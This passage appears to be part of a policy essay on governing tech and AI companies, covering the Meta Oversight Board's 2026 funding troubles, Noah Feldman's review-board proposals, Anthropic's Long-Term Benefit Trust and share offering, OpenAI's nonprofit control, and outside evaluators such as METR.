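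In early April 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* that Meta had told board members it might stop paying after 2028. Unnamed sources told Platformer that Meta had cut funding significantly that year and had signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028. The board's staff expected another round of layoffs, and Meta was referring fewer cases and policy questions to the board. Platformer linked the news to Meta's need to save money for AI infrastructure and its shift from human to automated moderation. One option under discussion was for the board to break with Meta and for the trust to then set up a new body to work for other platforms.

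Eight weeks later, on 28 May, the Board announced new money to keep it running through 2028. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, its co-chair Paolo Carozza said that Meta had also renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases and respond to recommendations. Rooprai and Singh put the sum at $13 million, less than half of what Meta had promised for a single year in 2024, though this was in addition to money already committed. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, cites a report by the technology site Engadget that Meta had transferred only half of the reduced amount for 2028 while talks about the Board's future continued.

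The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot punish members for a recent decision by taking back money it has already paid in. But it can stop adding money, which gives members who hope for another payment a reason to be careful long before the last one runs out. Just Security, a law and policy journal, calls the Board's dependence on a single contributor a vulnerability.

There is little sign so far that the Board has stopped criticising Meta. In September 2026, as Meta prepared to test community notes in South America, the Board warned the company about the risks of replacing independent fact-checkers but also saw advantages for free expression, the German site FinanzNachrichten reported in *Meta* (2026). In October the Board addressed excessive removal, the kind of complaint Feldman created it to hear, when it criticised Meta for taking down posts about the "No Kings" protests against Trump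 and about the Brazilian election. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company blamed technical glitches.

Feldman expected self-interest to hold a company to this arrangement, because it needs the public's trust and can no longer win it by pretence. Events in 2026 support him only modestly. Eight weeks after the bad publicity, Meta added money and renewed its commitment to work with the Board. But the new money runs only through 2028, and Platformer had reported that support might end after that year, which could still happen. The two sides were also negotiating before the report came out, so the publicity may have made little difference.

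The events of 2025 count more heavily against him. A company needs some people's trust more than others', and the people whose trust it needs can change. Rooprai and Singh note that many observers saw Meta's January overhaul as an attempt to calm conservative critics and fall in line with the incoming Trump administration. The Board was respected mainly by journalists, academics and campaigners, who could not help Meta much with that. Meta had created the Board out of self-interest during a crisis, and once the crisis had passed, the same self-interest gave it a reason to cut the Board's budget. This largely fits Feldman's account of why the powerful share power, but it undermines his reassurance that they will go on sharing it, at least without some mechanism that makes it against their interest to stop.

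The Board has been looking for work outside Meta. In July 2026 it warned that leading AI models might be restricting free expression. Karissa Bell (2026), in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, described the warning as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. But formal work for AI companies would require changes to the Board's legal documents, and Tolomia reports that Meta had not moved forward with them by May. The Board therefore needs Meta's consent to become less dependent on the company.

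Yoshino told Frazier and colleagues that if the Board were starting today, many platforms would fund it, not just Meta. In an article for Tech Policy Press, he and Ronaldo Lemos, another Board member, listed irrevocable funding among their minimum requirements for any similar body. A shared fund would make it much harder for one founder to close such a body. However, the other platforms have declined to join voluntarily, so making them pay would probably require a law.

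## Do the criticisms apply to AI companies?

The Oversight Board usually reviews a post after Meta has acted on it. An AI company's most serious decisions are whether to train or release a system, and a review afterwards could come too late. Feldman did not think a constitutional court would suit every such decision. In his 2020 talk he suggested other institutions for AI companies to borrow, and by 2023 he was advising on a quite different institution at Anthropic.

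### Review boards with a veto

Feldman's main model was the institutional review board, or IRB, a committee at a university or hospital that can approve or forbid proposed research. An IRB is technically part of the institution, but its members typically come from outside and the institution cannot overrule them. According to GovAI's transcript, Feldman thought it remarkable that companies had not tried this. A company could create its own IRB and fund it through a foundation, or hire an independent one. It would publicly promise that, for the next two or five years, it would submit its difficult decisions about deploying AI to the board, which could block them. He wanted these boards to be "choke points", because approval gives a company credibility only if the reviewers could have refused.

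Feldman had seen a weaker design fail in 2019, when Google appointed an outside council to advise it on AI, then dissolved it within about two weeks after protests over one of its members. He concluded that a company-appointed advisory group is unstable if the company reacts badly to criticism of its members.

AI companies also have secrets to protect, and nobody can fully explain how some of their systems reach a result. Feldman's example was a lender whose proprietary algorithm sorts applicants by creditworthiness. The lender would show reviewers what was "under the hood" in return for confidentiality, and the reviewers would tell the public whether the lender had used the best available methods to limit discrimination. They could also test the algorithm. Feldman cited Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, who argues that in many cases the only reliable check is to run an algorithm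 and measure the outcomes, much as campaigners once tested landlords and employers for bias.

Confidential review would solve one problem but create another for Feldman's own theory, which relies on outsiders to criticise published reasons. Outsiders cannot criticise evidence they have not seen, so the public would have to trust reviewers whom the company may be paying.

A university IRB's veto is also backed by law. In the United States, federal rules require IRB approval for most federally funded research on people, and a university may not approve a study that its board has rejected. A company that hired a review board could decline to renew the contract. Hadfield, who liked the idea of confidential review, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which private regulators compete for business but governments license them and require companies to hire one. Feldman's industry-wide regulators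 would have independent funding but no such legal backing. He admitted that people would suspect the member companies of controlling them, as they do with Hollywood's trade association.

Allan Dafoe, who then directed GovAI and chaired the talk, raised the most serious problem at the end. He suggested that decisions about speech are in many ways the easiest for a company like Facebook to hand over, because the right decision about a post seldom conflicts much with profit. He expected more difficulty with personalised advertising, or with the notifications that keep people using an app. Feldman spoke last but did not respond to this point, and instead urged people who design institutions to be modest, cautious and experimental.

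Feldman's argument about credibility partly answers the criticisms. A company will accept a veto as long as the credibility is worth more to it than whatever the reviewers might block. That was easy for Facebook, which lost almost nothing by restoring a photograph. At an AI company, reviewers might block the main product. On the AI commentator Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of Anthropic's share-offering documents, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Few companies would let a hired committee forbid that, so Dafoe's objection looks stronger now than in 2020.

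### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. The law requires its directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company said it wanted directors to strike that balance properly when the consequences of its decisions would "reach far beyond Anthropic". It therefore gave a group of outsiders the power to choose some of the directors.

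In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman write that they and the company "worked closely with" Feldman and his colleague Seth Berman on the trust's design. The lawyers do not say which ideas were Feldman's.

The trust holds a special class of shares that are worth almost nothing but carry the right to elect directors. Under the original terms, it would elect one of the five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The company picked the first trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors after consulting it. In July 2026 they added Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, according to Anthropic. In October they added the astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees can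 request information from the company, but it may withhold some, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality.

Anthropic changed its structure when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to the prospectus Anthropic filed that October (*Form S-1*, 2026). *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that this majority is four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly control one share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

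The Oversight Board has no comparable power, since it cannot remove any of Meta's directors. But it can order Meta to restore a post, while the trustees cannot order Anthropic to hold back a model. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that under the prospectus the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to appoint directors willing to block it. Even that might not be enough, because Kevin Frazier, who runs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule that such decisions go to the board of directors.

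The trustees have also been slow to use the power they do have. On 7 October, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) that one of the four board seats the trust fills had been vacant since a director resigned in May. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie.

### Secrecy, short terms and overrides

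Yoshino and Lemos called the trust "genuinely innovative" in their July 2026 article for Tech Policy Press, but objected that its governing agreement was secret, its trustees served terms of only one year, and shareholders could override it in ways that few people understood. They would prefer bodies that decide specific questions and publish their reasons, with members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for good cause.

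Critics had complained about secrecy for years. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In early October 2026, the public still could not read the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that might limit the trustees' choice of directors.

The share offering has made part of this complaint out of date. The prospectus describes each class of shares, who elects whom, and the risks of the arrangement. US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose such things to investors. The wider public, for whose benefit the trust exists, had been asking for this information since 2023.

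The threat of an override now seems to come less from outside investors than critics feared, and more from the founders. The original terms allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and the required majority was to grow over time. Morley and colleagues described this power as a "failsafe" for investors. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

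Founder control may protect the mission, as Anthropic intends. No single person controls the founders' votes, so they cannot act quite as Zuckerberg can. If no majority of founders agrees, those votes generally follow the ordinary shareholders', according to Popular AI. But founder control leaves the trust weakest while the people it might need to restrain still run the company. Mowshowitz expects the trust to take control once enough founders have left. Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, an old defence against hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

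The objection to one-year terms is weaker. Frazier told Klonick and Yoshino that people who serve for a year have little reason to think about the long term. The lawyers say short terms let trustees re-evaluate one another often. The other trustees decide on reappointment, so the company cannot simply drop a critic. But a trustee who disagrees with the rest could still be gone within months, which is a weakness because the body may one day need a lone dissenter.

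### Who would enforce it?

In a conversation with Frazier and colleagues, Klonick asked why a trust should be any better than an ordinary board at holding a company to its public purpose if that purpose is "just kind of written on paper". Under Delaware law, only shareholders, not the people affected by its products, can sue over how a public benefit corporation balances shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose.

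Her example was OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

Klonick spoke of trustees who thought Altman had departed from the public benefit, but the board of a nonprofit dismissed him, and no legal trust was involved. Stokel-Walker reports that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board, not to concern about safety. The episode shows that directors with a clear legal right to dismiss a chief executive could not make the dismissal last when the people who supplied the company's labour and money opposed it. It does not show that investors overturned a decision about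 safety.

"Amoral Drift," in the Harvard Law Review, and work by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter examine how investors can defeat a company's mission. The OpenAI case suggests that employees deserve as much attention. An AI company depends on a few researchers whom its rivals would gladly hire, and many of them own shares. Anthropic's trustees hold no shares, which removes one temptation but gives them no power over staff who do. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and employees could use their votes to override the trustees, much as OpenAI's staff overrode its board by threatening to leave.

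Yoshino shared Klonick's doubts and found it "really alarming" that the trust's documents were not public. But he thought the trust should be compared with the alternative. In a public benefit corporation without a trust, the founders and investors would choose every director. By that standard the trust is an improvement, though the comparison doesn't show whether it could win a serious dispute.

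OpenAI has since adopted something closer to the veto that Feldman proposed in 2020. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, a safety committee within the nonprofit can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Feldman's hired reviewers have no such agreement with a public official to support them.

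Whether it would use the power is uncertain. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this by having the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serve only on the foundation's board. Ordinarily, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, on the advice of an internal group.

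### Constitutions for models

The AI company Anthropic has also borrowed the word "constitution", for a published document that sets out the principles it wants Claude to follow. OpenAI has a similar document called the Model Spec. Suzanne Nossel, another member of the Oversight Board, has criticised Anthropic's constitution for having no enforcement mechanism and for not recognising any rights of Claude's users. Yoshino and Lemos repeat both criticisms in Tech Policy Press.

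The first criticism needs qualifying, because Anthropic does apply these principles when it trains Claude. But a constitution in Feldman's sense limits those who govern, and these principles guide Claude rather than limit Anthropic. If Anthropic rewrote the principles or trained a model that ignored them, no outside body could rule that it had violated them. Meta at least has to defend how it applies its own rules before the Oversight Board.

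Frazier added that people who drafted such documents admit that a small, insular group wrote them in a fairly improvised way. Yoshino prefers international human rights law, which many countries worked out over decades and which a company cannot rewrite. But if Douek is right that the Oversight Board has struggled to adapt that law to a company's decisions about speech, using it to set a rule on how much risk a new AI model may pose would be even harder.

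### What could an outsider have stopped in 2026?

Feldman's 2020 replies predate the trust, Altman's dismissal and the events of 2026, so they don't show how his theory applies to them. A simple test is whether, in each case, anyone outside the company's management could have prevented a decision they thought dangerous.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. It had made them voluntarily and could withdraw them, much as Meta could rewrite its content rules in 2025. The trustees could have replaced directors who supported the change, but they had no vote on it. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus shows that Anthropic will not slow down alone and wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. That position is reasonable if a lone pause would only give the lead to a less careful rival. It also means that a body with authority over one company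 cannot solve the problem, however independent it is.

The share offering brought in many new owners, but buyers of ordinary shares cannot outvote the founders on general matters and have no say over the trust's directors. This shields Anthropic from investors who might want it to take more risks, but it equally limits the power of any who might want it to take fewer.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which comes closest to the confidential access that Feldman described. In October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access much like employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, under which OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.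 These evaluators can publish a warning, which may be embarrassing enough to change a decision, but they cannot forbid anything. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners report to a public agency that can order a bank to stop.

Dario Amodei has himself asked for an outsider with that kind of power. In June he argued for legislation alongside self-governance because he considers law essential but slow. His November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* went further, proposing mandatory outside testing and government power to block risky training. If Congress passed such a law, it would address Klonick's question about enforcement in a way that no trust can.

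The head of Anthropic, which has a private institution of this kind, is asking for regulation. That fits poorly with the criticism that such institutions keep regulation away. But a company can support a law and still try to shape it to its advantage. A draft bill of Anthropic's leaked before the November essay, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Judging whether Anthropic's support for regulation would leave the public better protected therefore requires comparing the text of each bill with the state laws it would replace.
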